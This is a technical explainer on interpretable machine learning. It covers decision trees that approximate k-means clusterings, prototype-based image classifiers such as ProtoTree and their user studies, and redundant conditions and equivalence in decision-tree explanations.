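Suppose k-means divides six emails into two clusters by their numbers of links and images.

| Cluster | Emails (links, images) | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0), (0, 2), (3, 0) | (1, 0.67) |
| B | (2, 4), (4, 4), (4, 2) | (3.33, 3.33) |

An expert might call cluster A "personal" and cluster B "promotional". The clustering's error, the total squared distance between the cases and their centres, is 14, the lowest possible for two clusters.

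With these centres, an email is closer to B if 7 × links + 8 × images is more than 31. This is an oblique split. *SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) cites earlier work showing that trees with oblique splits can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, though they are harder to read.

An ordinary tree with two leaves has one split on one feature, which leaves five ways to divide the emails.

| Split | Misplaced emails | Cost | Cost ÷ 14 |
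|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 link | 1 | 15.75 | 1.125 |
| At most 2 links | 2 | 19.33 | 1.38 |
| At most 3 links | 1 | 19.75 | 1.41 |
| At most 1 image | 1 | 19.50 | 1.39 |
| At most 2 images | 1 | 18.75 | 1.34 |

Every split misplaces at least one email. The cheapest puts the email with three links and no images among the promotional ones.

The last column is the price of explainability, the tree's cost divided by the best k-means cost. Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues introduced this measure in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) and asked how high it can get.

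### Choosing cuts by counting mistakes

Dasgupta and colleagues show that the obvious way to get such a tree, running an ordinary tree program with the clusters as classes, can give a very poor clustering. In one example, two tight clusters of 500 points lie at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), and a third cluster has two points far above them, at (−2, *v*) and (2, *v*). A greedy program first separates the two large clusters, because this removes most of the impurity, but the same split also separates the two distant points. With only three leaves, at least one distant point must then share a leaf with a large cluster. If *v* is 100, that point alone adds almost 10,000 to the sum of squared distances to the centres, while the total for the best clustering is little more than 8. A tree that starts by splitting off the distant points avoids the problem.

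Their own algorithm, Iterative Mistake Minimization (IMM), builds the tree around the centres:

1. Take *k* centres, usually from k-means, and label each case with its nearest centre.
2. Among all cuts that leave at least one centre on each side, choose the one that separates the fewest cases from their own centres.
3. Ignore those misplaced cases when choosing later cuts, and repeat step 2 on each side until every leaf contains exactly one centre.

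In the example with the distant points, the cut that splits them off misplaces no points, so IMM chooses it first. In another example with five clusters, the four cuts misplace 1, 2, 12 and 0 points.

IMM counts mistakes without measuring how much each one adds to the cost. Four of the five splits of the emails misplace one email, so IMM could return any of those four, including the one with a cost of 19.75. With only two clusters, a program can easily compute the cost of every split and choose the lowest, as Dasgupta and colleagues recommend.

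### How high the price can get

For k-means, Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the squared error of IMM's tree is at most 8*hk* + 2 times that of the original clustering, where *h* is the depth of the tree. The depth can reach *k* − 1, so the bound can grow with the square of *k*. For ten clusters and a depth of nine, the bound is 722 times the original error. With two clusters, the best single cut gives at most four times the optimal error, and for some datasets with many features every cut gives nearly three times the optimal error or more.

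They also studied k-medians, which is like k-means but adds up the absolute differences in each feature instead of the squared differences. Under k-medians, the error of IMM's tree is at most 2*h* + 1 times the lowest possible error, or 19 times for a depth of nine. They also proved that, for some datasets, this ratio must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of *k* for any tree with *k* leaves, under either measure.

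Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, narrowed these ranges considerably.

| | k-medians | k-means |
|---|---|---|
| IMM's guarantee | Proportional to *k* | Proportional to *k*² |
| Best guarantee | 1 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*k* − 1)) | Proportional to *k* ln ln *k* |
| Price for the worst known datasets | About ln *k* | Proportional to *k* |

For k-medians, the best guarantee is that a tree's total distance is at most 3.83 times that of nearest-centre assignment for ten clusters, and 6.18 times for a hundred. It comes from a simple algorithm that makes random cuts and keeps those that separate centres. Suppose a case is at distance 1 from its own centre and at a very large distance *D* from the other *k* − 1 centres, each of which lies in the direction of a different feature. The chance that a random cut separates the case from a centre is proportional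 to the distance between them. While *j* distant centres remain, the next cut therefore removes the near centre with a probability of about 1/(*jD*). Losing the near centre adds about *D* to the case's distance, so the expected increase is about 1/*j*. Adding these increases for every *j* from *k* − 1 down to 1, plus the original distance of 1, gives the guarantee of 1 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(*k* − 1)). Gupta and colleagues' main achievement was to prove that no other arrangement of centres is worse for this algorithm.

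This guarantee applies to the average over the random cuts, so an unlucky run can do worse. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes an AI research agent that proved an algorithm can always achieve the same factor without random cuts if the number of clusters or features is fixed. Gupta and colleagues prove that, in general, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a cost below about (ln *k*)/2 times that of the best tree, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

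For k-means, fewer features help. Charikar and Hu (2021) give an upper bound on the loss that, ignoring logarithmic factors, grows roughly as *k* to the power 1 − 2/*d*, where *d* is the number of features. With two features the power is zero, so only the logarithmic factors remain.

All these bounds allow for the worst possible data. *Explainable Clustering Beyond Worst-Case Guarantees* (2024) points out that the original bounds hold however well or badly a dataset is clustered. They are therefore a poor guide to how much is lost by using a tree on data with clear clusters.

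### Adding leaves

A tree can follow the original clusters more closely if several leaves belong to the same cluster. *ExKMC* (Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian, 2020) starts with IMM's tree and adds splits up to a limit chosen by the user. For each possible split, the program assigns each side to the original centre with the lowest total squared distance to its points. It then makes the split that most reduces the total across the tree. Because the centres stay fixed, the program doesn't have to recompute them for every candidate, and the total never rises as the tree grows.

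For the emails, suppose the first tree splits at one link. ExKMC then divides the emails with more than one link by whether they have at most one image:

- At most one link: personal.
- More than one link and at most one image: personal.
- More than one link and more than one image: promotional.

One extra leaf puts the email with three links and no images back in the personal cluster. The cost returns to 14, and the price falls from 1.125 to 1.

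Frost and colleagues tested ExKMC on ten real and two artificial datasets. They report that IMM's trees, with one leaf per cluster, typically give a sum of squared distances to the cluster centres 5–30% higher than k-means does. With two to four times as many leaves as clusters, ExKMC came within 1–2% of k-means on eleven of the datasets. The exception was CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, where the features were individual pixels. No tree method came close to k-means on it, probably because a single pixel gives little information about a picture.

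The extra leaves also make the tree take longer to read. For four clusters of newsgroup messages, IMM's tree tested for three words, while an ExKMC tree with eight leaves tested for seven. That is still manageable, but a tree for twenty clusters with four leaves per cluster would have eighty leaves.

### Clusters with curved boundaries

K-means can separate two clusters only with a straight boundary, so it fails on shapes such as two interlocking crescents. Kernel k-means can handle some of these shapes by comparing cases through a similarity function, called a kernel, which amounts to running k-means on transformed features. Its centres are averages in the transformed space and typically match no combination of the original feature values, so an expert can't inspect them as a profile of ages or blood pressures.

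*Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees* (Fleissner, Vankadara and Ghoshdastidar, 2024) adapts IMM to this problem. Its method, Kernel IMM, computes new features, each from a single original feature, and runs IMM on them. It then translates each cut back into a question about whether an original feature lies within an interval, such as "Is body temperature between 36 and 38 degrees?" For the popular Gaussian kernel, the guarantee is proportional to *dk*², a factor of *d* worse than IMM's. For some other kernels no guarantee is possible, because there are datasets where kernel k-means achieves an objective of zero but every tree with *k* leaves has a positive objective.

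One leaf per cluster is often too few for curved shapes, so Fleissner and colleagues also developed two ways to add leaves. Kernel ExKMC lowers the clustering cost, while Kernel Expand reduces the number of misplaced cases. On an artificial dataset with three clusters, three leaves were not enough to approximate the clustering, and both methods extended the tree to six leaves. Fleissner and colleagues tested only small datasets. When Argov and Wagner tried Kernel IMM on larger ones, it did not finish within three hours.

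Argov and Wagner's program, SpEx, can fit a tree to any clustering, even one without centres. It links every pair of cases in the same cluster and chooses cuts that break few of these links relative to the number in each part. It is faster and more general than Kernel IMM, but has no comparable limit on how much clustering quality is lost by using a tree.

### A low price can hide a different grouping

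Fleissner and colleagues noticed that the price was close to 1 even for some trees whose groups differed considerably from the original clusters. This can also happen with ordinary k-means. Suppose the data are so noisy that the best clustering costs only 10% less than putting every case in one cluster. No grouping can cost more than the single cluster, so even a random one has a price of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A tree that costs 5% more than the best clustering on such data has lost 45% of the best clustering's improvement over a single cluster.

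Developers should therefore also report the sum of squared distances to the centre when all the points are in a single cluster. For the six emails this is 32.83. K-means reduces it by 18.83 and the best two-leaf tree by 17.08, so the tree keeps 91% of the reduction from k-means.

Comparing the groups themselves is a more direct check. Argov and Wagner did this with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The trees in the table come from EMN, an improved version of IMM, and have one leaf per cluster.

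| Data | Clusters | Tree and k-means | K-means and true classes | Tree and true classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours | 2 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Dried beans | 7 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Newsgroup messages | 20 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

A single split reproduced the two tumour clusters exactly. For the beans, the tree moved many cases to other clusters but matched the true varieties almost as well as k-means did. K-means can be wrong too, so moving a case to another cluster isn't necessarily a mistake. For the newsgroup messages, however, the tree lost most of the agreement with the true topics.

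The digit and message datasets are unusually hard for a tree because their features were hundreds of numbers produced by neural networks. A cluster may depend slightly on all of them, while a tree with ten leaves can test at most nine. A person couldn't have interpreted splits on those features, so the low scores matter less for interpretability than they seem to. The bean dataset, which has only 16 features, is a fairer test.

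### Approving the centres is not approving the tree

Suppose an expert has approved the two email centres as typical personal and promotional messages. The developer then replaces k-means with the two-leaf tree, which classifies the email with three links and no images as promotional, even though its squared distance is 4.4 from the personal centre and 11.2 from the promotional one. The two averages the expert approved don't show where the tree's boundary lies.

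The developer could instead show the expert the averages of the tree's leaves, which are (0, 1) and (3.25, 2.5). But moving the misplaced email has shifted both averages, so it is now closer to its new leaf's average than to the other leaf's. A program that compared each email with these new centres would not flag any email. The comparison has to use the centres the expert approved, or the expert has to review the new ones.

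A tree with extra leaves still needs this check. The three-leaf tree agrees with k-means on all six emails, but it classifies a new email with no links and ten images as personal, even though the promotional centre is much closer. Developers should measure how often the tree and the nearest centre disagree on cases they didn't use to build the tree, and show the expert some of those cases. They should also show examples from each leaf separately. In the three-leaf tree, the personal cluster includes a leaf for emails with several links and at most one image, and the cluster's centre, which has one link, describes those emails poorly.

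## Do image prototypes in a tree show what the model looks at?

An expert can read a cluster centre as a profile if its features are ages or blood pressures, but individual pixels in a photograph mean little. Some neural networks therefore learn prototypes, reference points that developers can show as pieces of training photographs. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a well-known example, which might identify a bird because its wing resembles a wing in a training photograph. ProtoPNet adds up the evidence from 2,000 prototypes to distinguish 200 bird species. Its successor, ProtoTree, arranges about 200 prototypes in a decision tree.

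### How ProtoTree classifies a photograph

Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, combine a neural network with a tree that has one prototype at each split. The program classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. The network turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells contains a vector, here a list of 256 numbers for birds or 128 for cars.
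2. At each split, the program compares the prototype, a vector of the same length, with all 49 cells and finds the nearest.
3. It converts the distance *d* to that cell into a similarity, *e*⁻ᵈ, which is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the distance grows.
4. The image goes right ("present") with a weight equal to the similarity, and left ("absent") with the remaining weight.

In one of Nauta and colleagues' examples, a bird is a scarlet tanager if it has a red chest and a black wing but no black stripe near the eye. Suppose the distances to these three prototypes are 0.1, 0.2 and 1.2. The similarities are then 0.90, 0.82 and 0.30, and the tanager leaf gets a weight of 0.90 × 0.82 × (1 − 0.30), or about 0.52. The other leaves share the remaining weight, and the prediction is a weighted average of the class probabilities in all the leaves.

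These gradual weights let the program train the network and the prototypes together through repeated small changes that reduce the error. After training, the program prunes leaves that give nearly the same probability to every class. It then performs projection, replacing each prototype with the nearest vector from a training photograph. Each prototype now has a picture, which is the part of the photograph at that cell's position. Projection barely affected accuracy because the prototypes were already very close to real patches.

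The finished tree can also send each image down a single path, going right whenever the similarity is above 0.5 (a distance below about 0.69). For birds, this gave the same prediction as the weighted version on 98.7% of test images. A reader then follows about eight splits on average and at most nine.

### Accuracy then and now

Nauta and colleagues tested ProtoTree on the CUB bird photographs and on a collection covering 196 car models. The maximum tree depth was nine for birds and 11 for cars.

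| Model | Bird accuracy | Bird prototypes | Car accuracy | Car prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 2,000 | 86.1% | 1,960 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 202 | 86.6% | 195 |
| Five ProtoTrees combined | 87.2% | 1,008 | 91.5% | 977 |
| Best black box in the comparison | 87.5% | – | 93.8% | – |

ProtoTree's lead over ProtoPNet may come more from the underlying network than from the tree. ProtoTree used a larger network, ResNet-50, which for birds was pretrained on photographs of plants and animals. In *This Looks Better than That* (2024), ProtoPNet with a ResNet-50 reached 81.1% on birds, about a point below ProtoTree. The tree's clearer benefit is that it needs far fewer prototypes.

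These results are more than five years old, and later prototype models are more accurate. ProtoPNeXt, the model introduced in *This Looks Better than That*, reached 86.4% on birds with the same type of network. The often quoted figure of 87.0% is for a version chosen by its score on the test images, which slightly overstates its accuracy. But ProtoPNeXt isn't a tree, so it has no short path to read.

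Some later models are harder to read in full. ProtoViT, described in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (2024), learns ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species and builds each prototype from four smaller pieces, which makes 8,000 pieces in total.

### Cluster centres inside a network

Developers can also add prototypes to a network that is already trained. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called KMEx. It runs k-means separately on the training images of each class, using the network's vector for each whole image. A new image gets the class of the nearest centre. On seven datasets, accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's, usually with only five centres per class.

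Every KMEx centre was the nearest for some training images, but between 16% and 70% of ProtoPNet's prototypes, depending on the dataset, were never the nearest. Gautam and colleagues call these prototypes "ghosted" and say they give a false impression of which concepts the model needs. This criticism may be slightly unfair to ProtoPNet, which adds up similarities to many prototypes, so a prototype that is never the nearest can still affect a prediction.

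Gautam and colleagues illustrate a centre with the training images closest to it, as developers do for clusters of patches. These images only approximate the centre. ProtoTree's projection avoids the approximation by making the prototype equal to the vector of a real patch. In both methods, however, which images count as close depends on numbers that the network computes and a person can't read.

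### Close for the network, different for a person

A reader can tell what a split on blood pressure tests, but a picture of a red chest doesn't show whether the network responds to the colour, shape or texture of the feathers. The rectangle may also be in the wrong place, because each cell of the grid corresponds to a square of about 32 × 32 pixels but its vector can contain information from a much larger area. Networks that score named concepts have the same problem.

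Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the network gives two patches a high similarity score exactly when they look similar to a person. They found patches that scored high but look different to people, and patches that scored low but look alike.

In their first experiment, they tried to move a match to an unrelated part of the bird by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In one case, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had given the actual head. It still predicted the right species, so a person could not tell from the prediction that the explanation had become absurd. With two different networks, they could move at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% and 93% of the test images. Training the networks to resist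 such changes reduced these rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 20 percentage points.

Changes like these are unlikely to occur by chance because they have to be designed. The second experiment is more worrying because it used ordinary JPEG compression. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, which could happen by accident if the pictures came from different sources. Three networks then scored 80–82% on test photographs compressed in the same way, but only 45–50% on the originals. The networks had evidently learnt to use traces of compression to identify the species, and the pictures of the prototypes did not show this.

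Compressing a random half of all the training photographs largely solved the problem. Accuracy on the originals rose to 76–78%, close to the 76–80% that the networks reach with ordinary training. But developers will take this precaution only if they already suspect that compression matters.

Hoffmann and colleagues did not test ProtoTree, but ProtoTree compares vectors in much the same way. A tree that follows a single path could be more sensitive, because a fall in similarity from 0.6 to 0.4 sends the image down a different branch, whereas in ProtoPNet the same fall only removes some of the evidence. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) gives a more extreme example of the gap between network and human similarity, in which a bird classifier remained 85% accurate with pictures of cars as its prototypes.

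### How people judged the matches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether image prototypes help people judge predictions. They ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited online. The studies covered ProtoTree, ProtoPNet and two methods that highlight parts of an image, Grad-CAM and BagNet. Participants saw bird photographs without species names, so they had to rely on the explanations instead of knowledge of birds.

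In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they chose the correct prediction from four options. ProtoTree's bird tree had 511 splits before pruning, which overwhelmed people in pilot tests. Kim and colleagues therefore showed participants the model's path and let them decide only the last two splits. The last row of the table covers photographs that the model had classified correctly.

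| | ProtoTree | ProtoPNet | Grad-CAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions believed | 66.0% | 73.2% | 72.4% | 75.6% |
| Wrong predictions believed | 62.8% | 53.6% | 67.2% | 57.6% |
| Right choice among four | 33.8% | 54.5% | 71.2% | 45.6% |

Participants believed ProtoTree's wrong predictions almost as often as its correct ones. In the four-way choice, where guessing gives 25%, they were right about a third of the time. If the two splits were equally hard and independent, they were right about 58% of the time at each, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The table doesn't prove that Grad-CAM's highlighted regions are twice as useful as ProtoTree's pictures, because the task differed between the methods.

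Participants had difficulty judging whether a prototype was present. When Kim and colleagues asked them to rate the similarity of each match, the correlation between their ratings and ProtoTree's scores was only 0.06, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The tree structure does not seem to have confused them, since they answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple decision tree correctly.

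That correlation may exaggerate the disagreement. In one example from the study, all of ProtoTree's scores along a path were between 0.960 and 0.993. If most scores were that close, people's ratings could hardly follow the differences, even if people agreed that the patches matched. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that people are unreliable when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and that *HIVE* hid the similarity scores the models use. These are good reasons not to rely heavily on the 0.06 correlation, but they do less to explain the poor results in the four-way choice, which required no fine-scale ratings.

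Participants valued the explanations despite their own results. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. But they were not bird experts, and an ornithologist might have noticed more of the errors.

### Finding out why two patches match

One way to address these problems is to test which visual property produces a match. *This Looks Like That, Because... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes a program that changes a photograph's hue, saturation, shape, texture or contrast and measures how much its similarity to the prototype falls. If a blue bird still matches after the program turns it purple, hue wasn't important to the match.

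A person can easily misread why a network matched an image patch to a prototype. In one example, a person would probably look for something green, but the network had matched the patches because of their dotted texture, contrast and shape. A similar misreading is possible in a ProtoTree printed by Nauta and colleagues, where a picture of a green leaf helped to separate the gray catbird from the black tern. Terns in the training photographs usually had sky or water around them, so a reader has good reason to suspect that the tree relies on the background. But the picture doesn't show whether the tree responds to the color green or to the texture of leaves.

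The method measures only the properties its developers thought to vary. For example, a test of hue and shape might not reveal that a network relied on compression.

Another remedy is to show several matching patches, as the ProtoConcepts model does. If the patches have different colours but the same shape, a reader can guess that shape matters. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) point out that the reader still has to infer the concept. They also discuss using a language model to describe each match in words, but warn that the description may not reflect how the classifier reached its decision.

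### Training prototypes to match human categories

Other researchers try to change what the network learns. PIP-Net trains on pairs of altered copies of the same photograph and rewards the network for finding the same prototypes in both, which makes small changes in colour or position less likely to prevent a match. LucidPPN learns colour separately from shape and texture. The R3 framework uses people's ratings of prototypes to select, reweight and retrain them.

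Users can also remove prototypes that reflect an accidental feature of the training data. In a program called ProtoPDebug, they mark these prototypes, and further training discourages the network from learning them again. Elhadri and colleagues warn that human feedback can lower accuracy if the network's useful features don't match people's intuitions.

Finding the bad prototypes can take a lot of work. For an experiment in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), researchers added misleading patches to the bird photographs, trained a ProtoPNet on them, and inspected all 1,509 of its prototypes. They found 27 that clearly showed the patches. A tree with 200 prototypes would be much quicker to check.

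Nauta and colleagues noticed that prototypes near the root of the tree were sometimes less meaningful, probably because a single patch had to divide many different species into two groups. As a possible solution, *What Do You See in Common?* (2024) presents a model that follows the evolutionary tree of species instead of learning its own tree. Each branch has several prototypes, so the model can look for several traits that related species share.

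### What recent evaluations found

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) used 22 measures and four image datasets to compare ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool, a model in which species share prototypes. PIP-Net did best overall. On birds, it was 74.0% accurate, compared with 70.2% for ProtoPNet and 67.3% for ProtoPool. These figures are lower than in the original papers because the training procedure was different, so they are useful mainly for comparing the three models.

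For a typical bird photograph, about 68 of PIP-Net's prototypes had a similarity of at least a tenth of the highest score, compared with about 1,350 of ProtoPNet's. Even 68 pictures are a lot to check for one prediction. Although PIP-Net was more accurate and had fewer active prototypes, its prototypes overlapped the background behind the bird more than ProtoPNet's did. A procedure for removing ProtoPNet's background prototypes hardly changed the overlap.

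Using a newer network doesn't guarantee that prototypes will match parts of the object. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows two bird photographs in which a ProtoPNet built on a modern vision transformer responded mostly to areas outside the bird, while the paper's own method located the head, wings, tail and legs. Two photographs are too few to show how often either result occurs.

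*Tell me why* (2025) reports a more systematic check of 77 prototypes. For each one, it used 50 random images in which the prototype had contributed to the prediction and measured how many showed the same thing. One prototype always corresponded to a bird's breast, and another corresponded to a human in 82% of the images. A third responded to text in the pictures, such as a signature, which could be an unwanted shortcut. A single picture from projection might not have revealed this.

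*DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) makes prototypes more consistent without using class labels. It assigns each part of an image to one of 1,024 learnt concepts and uses at most 16 concepts per image. It also records how each concept looks, such as which type of wheel a car has. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, it was 83.2% accurate, compared with 83.4% for the original network. Its concepts were more consistent across images than those of models that rely on language, and a user study confirmed this.

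This improves the quality of the parts, but DisParQ's predictions are harder to follow than a tree's. A small transformer combines the concepts before the final classification, so a list of 16 parts doesn't give the reader a rule for the predicted class. A tree could use the presence of each concept as a feature, though it might lose accuracy by ignoring the details of how the parts look.

In *ProtoSSL* (2026), final-year medical students compared prototypes for classifying heart traces. They preferred those that a network had learnt without diagnostic labels, although the resulting classifier was slightly less accurate. In one example, the preferred prototype showed a clearer form of a pattern that doctors use in diagnosis. A clearer prototype may be easier to recognise, but the students' preference doesn't show that they would catch a wrong diagnosis. Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53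 papers and found that researchers rarely test prototype models with experts on real tasks, mainly because of the cost and effort.

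## Is the path through a tree a good explanation?

Even when a reader understands every feature in a tree, the path to a prediction may explain it poorly, because some conditions on the path may not affect the result.

In the email tree, an email with one link and an unknown sender follows the path "unknown sender, fewer than two links, so legitimate". The condition on the sender is redundant, because the tree classifies every email with fewer than two links as legitimate. Someone who reads only the path might think that the sender mattered.

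In *No silver bullet*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) compare paths with a stricter kind of explanation, often called a sufficient reason. This is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction, but would not if any value were removed. For the email above, the only sufficient reason is "fewer than two links". For a spam email, both conditions on the path are necessary. An email from a known sender with one link has two separate sufficient reasons, the sender and the number of links, but its path contains only the sender.

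### How common idle conditions are

In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) used two programs to train trees on 67 public datasets. On average, 32.1% of the paths in one program's trees and 46.9% in the other's contained at least one idle condition. They also checked 24 example trees from textbooks and other publications, and every tree had at least one such path.

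Several of those examples have only three leaves, like the email tree. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) describes one from a textbook by Zhou that separates crosses from circles by their coordinates, and one of its three paths has an idle condition. Every three-leaf tree with two classes and a different feature at each split has such a path. The two lower leaves have different classes, so one of them must have the same class as the leaf directly below the root. Any input that meets the second condition on the path to that lower leaf gets this class, whatever the answer at the root.

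Even an optimised tree can have paths with conditions that aren't needed to determine the prediction. In four published trees from OSDT and GOSDT, between 55% and 75% of the paths had such conditions. One path in OSDT's tree for tic-tac-toe tests five features, although two of them are enough to determine the prediction.

All but one of the conditions on a path can be unnecessary. Suppose a filter flags any email that contains at least one of ten forbidden words. A tree has to check the words one at a time, so one path finds the first nine words absent and the tenth present. The presence of the tenth word alone is a sufficient reason to flag the email. Izza and colleagues prove that every correct tree for such a rule has a path like this, whatever order it checks the words in.

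Long paths also occur in trees learnt from real data. In a tree for thyroid disease, one path had 40 conditions, but its sufficient reasons involved only five or six features. This difference is partly because deep trees test the same feature repeatedly. In a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev found that at least ten of the 19 conditions on one path were idle.

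### Finding a sufficient reason

A program can shorten a path in four steps:

1. Start with all the conditions on the path.
2. Remove one, and check whether a case that meets the others could reach a leaf with a different class.
3. If it could, put the condition back. Otherwise, leave it out.
4. Do the same for each remaining condition.

For the email with one link, the program first removes "unknown sender". The only spam leaf requires at least two links, so no email with fewer can reach it, and the program leaves the condition out. It then removes "fewer than two links", but an email could now reach the spam leaf, so the program puts that condition back.

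Each check takes one pass through the tree, so the total time grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of features. With the first of their two training programs, Izza and colleagues needed an average of 0.06 seconds to remove the idle conditions from a whole tree, compared with 70 seconds to train it.

The result is irreducible, but it may not be the shortest reason. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has both a job and savings. For an applicant with all three, "guarantor" is a sufficient reason, and so is "job and savings". If the program starts from all three facts and removes the guarantor first, it returns "job and savings", the longer reason.

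A single case can also have too many sufficient reasons to list. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) constructs a tree with 1,203 nodes in which one case has at least 2²⁰⁰ of them. If a developer shows a user just one, the user cannot see that the developer chose it from many.

### Why trees are easier to question than neural networks

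*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how hard it is to compute answers to questions about their predictions. The models have two classes and yes-or-no features. In the table, "quick" means the computing time grows only moderately (polynomially) with the size of the model.

| Question | Decision tree | Neural network |
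|---|---|---|
| Do these feature values guarantee the prediction? | Quick | coNP-complete |
| How few features must change to reverse it? | Quick | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of values that guarantees it? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many cases with these values are positive? | Quick | #P-complete |

The coNP-complete and #P-complete problems, like NP-complete ones, probably have no fast general algorithm. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve NP-complete ones instantly.

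Trees are easier to analyze than neural networks because their leaves divide all possible cases into a short list of groups. To find the smallest change that reverses a prediction, a program counts how many conditions the case fails for each leaf of the other class and takes the lowest count. To count positive cases, it adds up the number of cases in each positive leaf. A neural network has no such list, and every known method for these tasks takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case.

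The comparison with linear models is less clear. The smallest sufficient reason is quick to find for a linear model, but counting positive cases is hard. These results also describe how hard the tasks are for a computer, not for a reader. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one.

### Different trees with the same predictions

The email tree could equally well start with the question about links.

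```
Are there at least two links?
├── no:  legitimate (3 emails)
└── yes: Is the sender known?
         ├── yes: legitimate (2 emails)
         └── no:  spam (5 emails)
```

This tree makes the same prediction as the original for every possible email. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) calls such trees predictively equivalent. Their paths can still differ. For a one-link email from a known sender, the original path is "known sender" and the new one is "fewer than two links". Both trees have the same sufficient reasons, because sufficient reasons depend only on the predictions.

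The same feature can also have different importance in equivalent trees. A common measure, Gini importance, adds up how much each feature's splits reduce impurity. In the original email tree, the sender accounts for 67% of the reduction and links for 33%, while in the new tree the figures are 57% and 43%. McTavish and colleagues give a starker example with two yes-or-no features, where a case is positive only if both are true and all four combinations are equally common. Whichever feature the tree tests second appears twice as important as the other. Measures that depend only on predictions avoid this problem. One is permutation importance, which measures how much accuracy falls when a feature's values are shuffled among the cases.

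Missing values cause a more practical difficulty. If an email has one link but its sender isn't recorded, a program following the original tree cannot get past the first question, even though the tree would classify the email as legitimate whatever the answer. McTavish and colleagues tested this on four datasets with CART trees of depth three, deleting each value with a probability of 50%. By checking whether the known values already fixed the prediction, however the missing ones might be filled in, they could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as by following the path.

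They solve this by writing the tree as one short rule for each class. Besides the familiar spam rule, the email tree gets a rule for legitimate email, which applies if the sender is known *or* there are fewer than two links.

The program collects the paths to each class and simplifies them to the shortest equivalent rule. The rule doesn't set an order for the questions, so a user can start with whichever feature is cheapest to obtain. In tests with random feature costs, McTavish and colleagues lowered the average cost of a prediction on all four datasets by using reinforcement learning to choose the order.

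Rewriting also shows when different trees make the same predictions. For the COMPAS data, McTavish and colleagues listed every tree with a depth of at most three whose penalised error was within 0.02 of the best. They found about 12,800 trees on average, but only about 2,100 distinct sets of predictions.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev object that simplifying the rules can take exponential time. They stopped the simplification program on one 45-node tree after almost 42 hours. A rule can also have several equally short forms, so comparing simplified rules works only if the program always chooses the same form. They propose comparing the trees directly. Two trees are equivalent unless a path in one and a path in the other lead to different classes and some case could follow both. This comparison took 3.7 seconds for trees with 1,203 nodes.

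The direct comparison is clearly better for checking large trees, but Marques-Silva and Ignatiev designed their test trees to be difficult for simplification. On a tree small enough to read, simplification is usually fast, and it gives the reader a pair of rules instead of only a yes or no.

### Accurate overall, poor in one leaf

A sufficient reason guarantees what a tree will predict, but the prediction may still be wrong. Suppose a tree puts 900 people in leaves that are 95% accurate and another 100 in a leaf that is 60% accurate. Its overall accuracy is 91.5%, which overstates how reliable the prediction is for someone in the last leaf.

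Němeček, Pevný and Marecek (2023), in *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations*, judge a tree by the accuracy of its worst leaf. One leaf in their tree for the COMPAS data predicts that people under 23 with up to three prior offences will reoffend within two years. That prediction was wrong for 40% of the new cases that reached the leaf, so a reader who took the path as a general rule about young defendants would be misled.

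Their method uses mixed-integer optimisation, in which a solver searches for the best solution that satisfies a list of constraints. Here the solver looks for the tree with the highest *Q*, a number that cannot exceed the accuracy of any leaf. They limited trees to a depth of four and required at least 50 training cases per leaf. On the pol dataset, the worst leaf of a CART tree was 57.1% accurate on new cases, while the worst leaf of their tree was 86.5% accurate. The two trees had similar overall accuracy.

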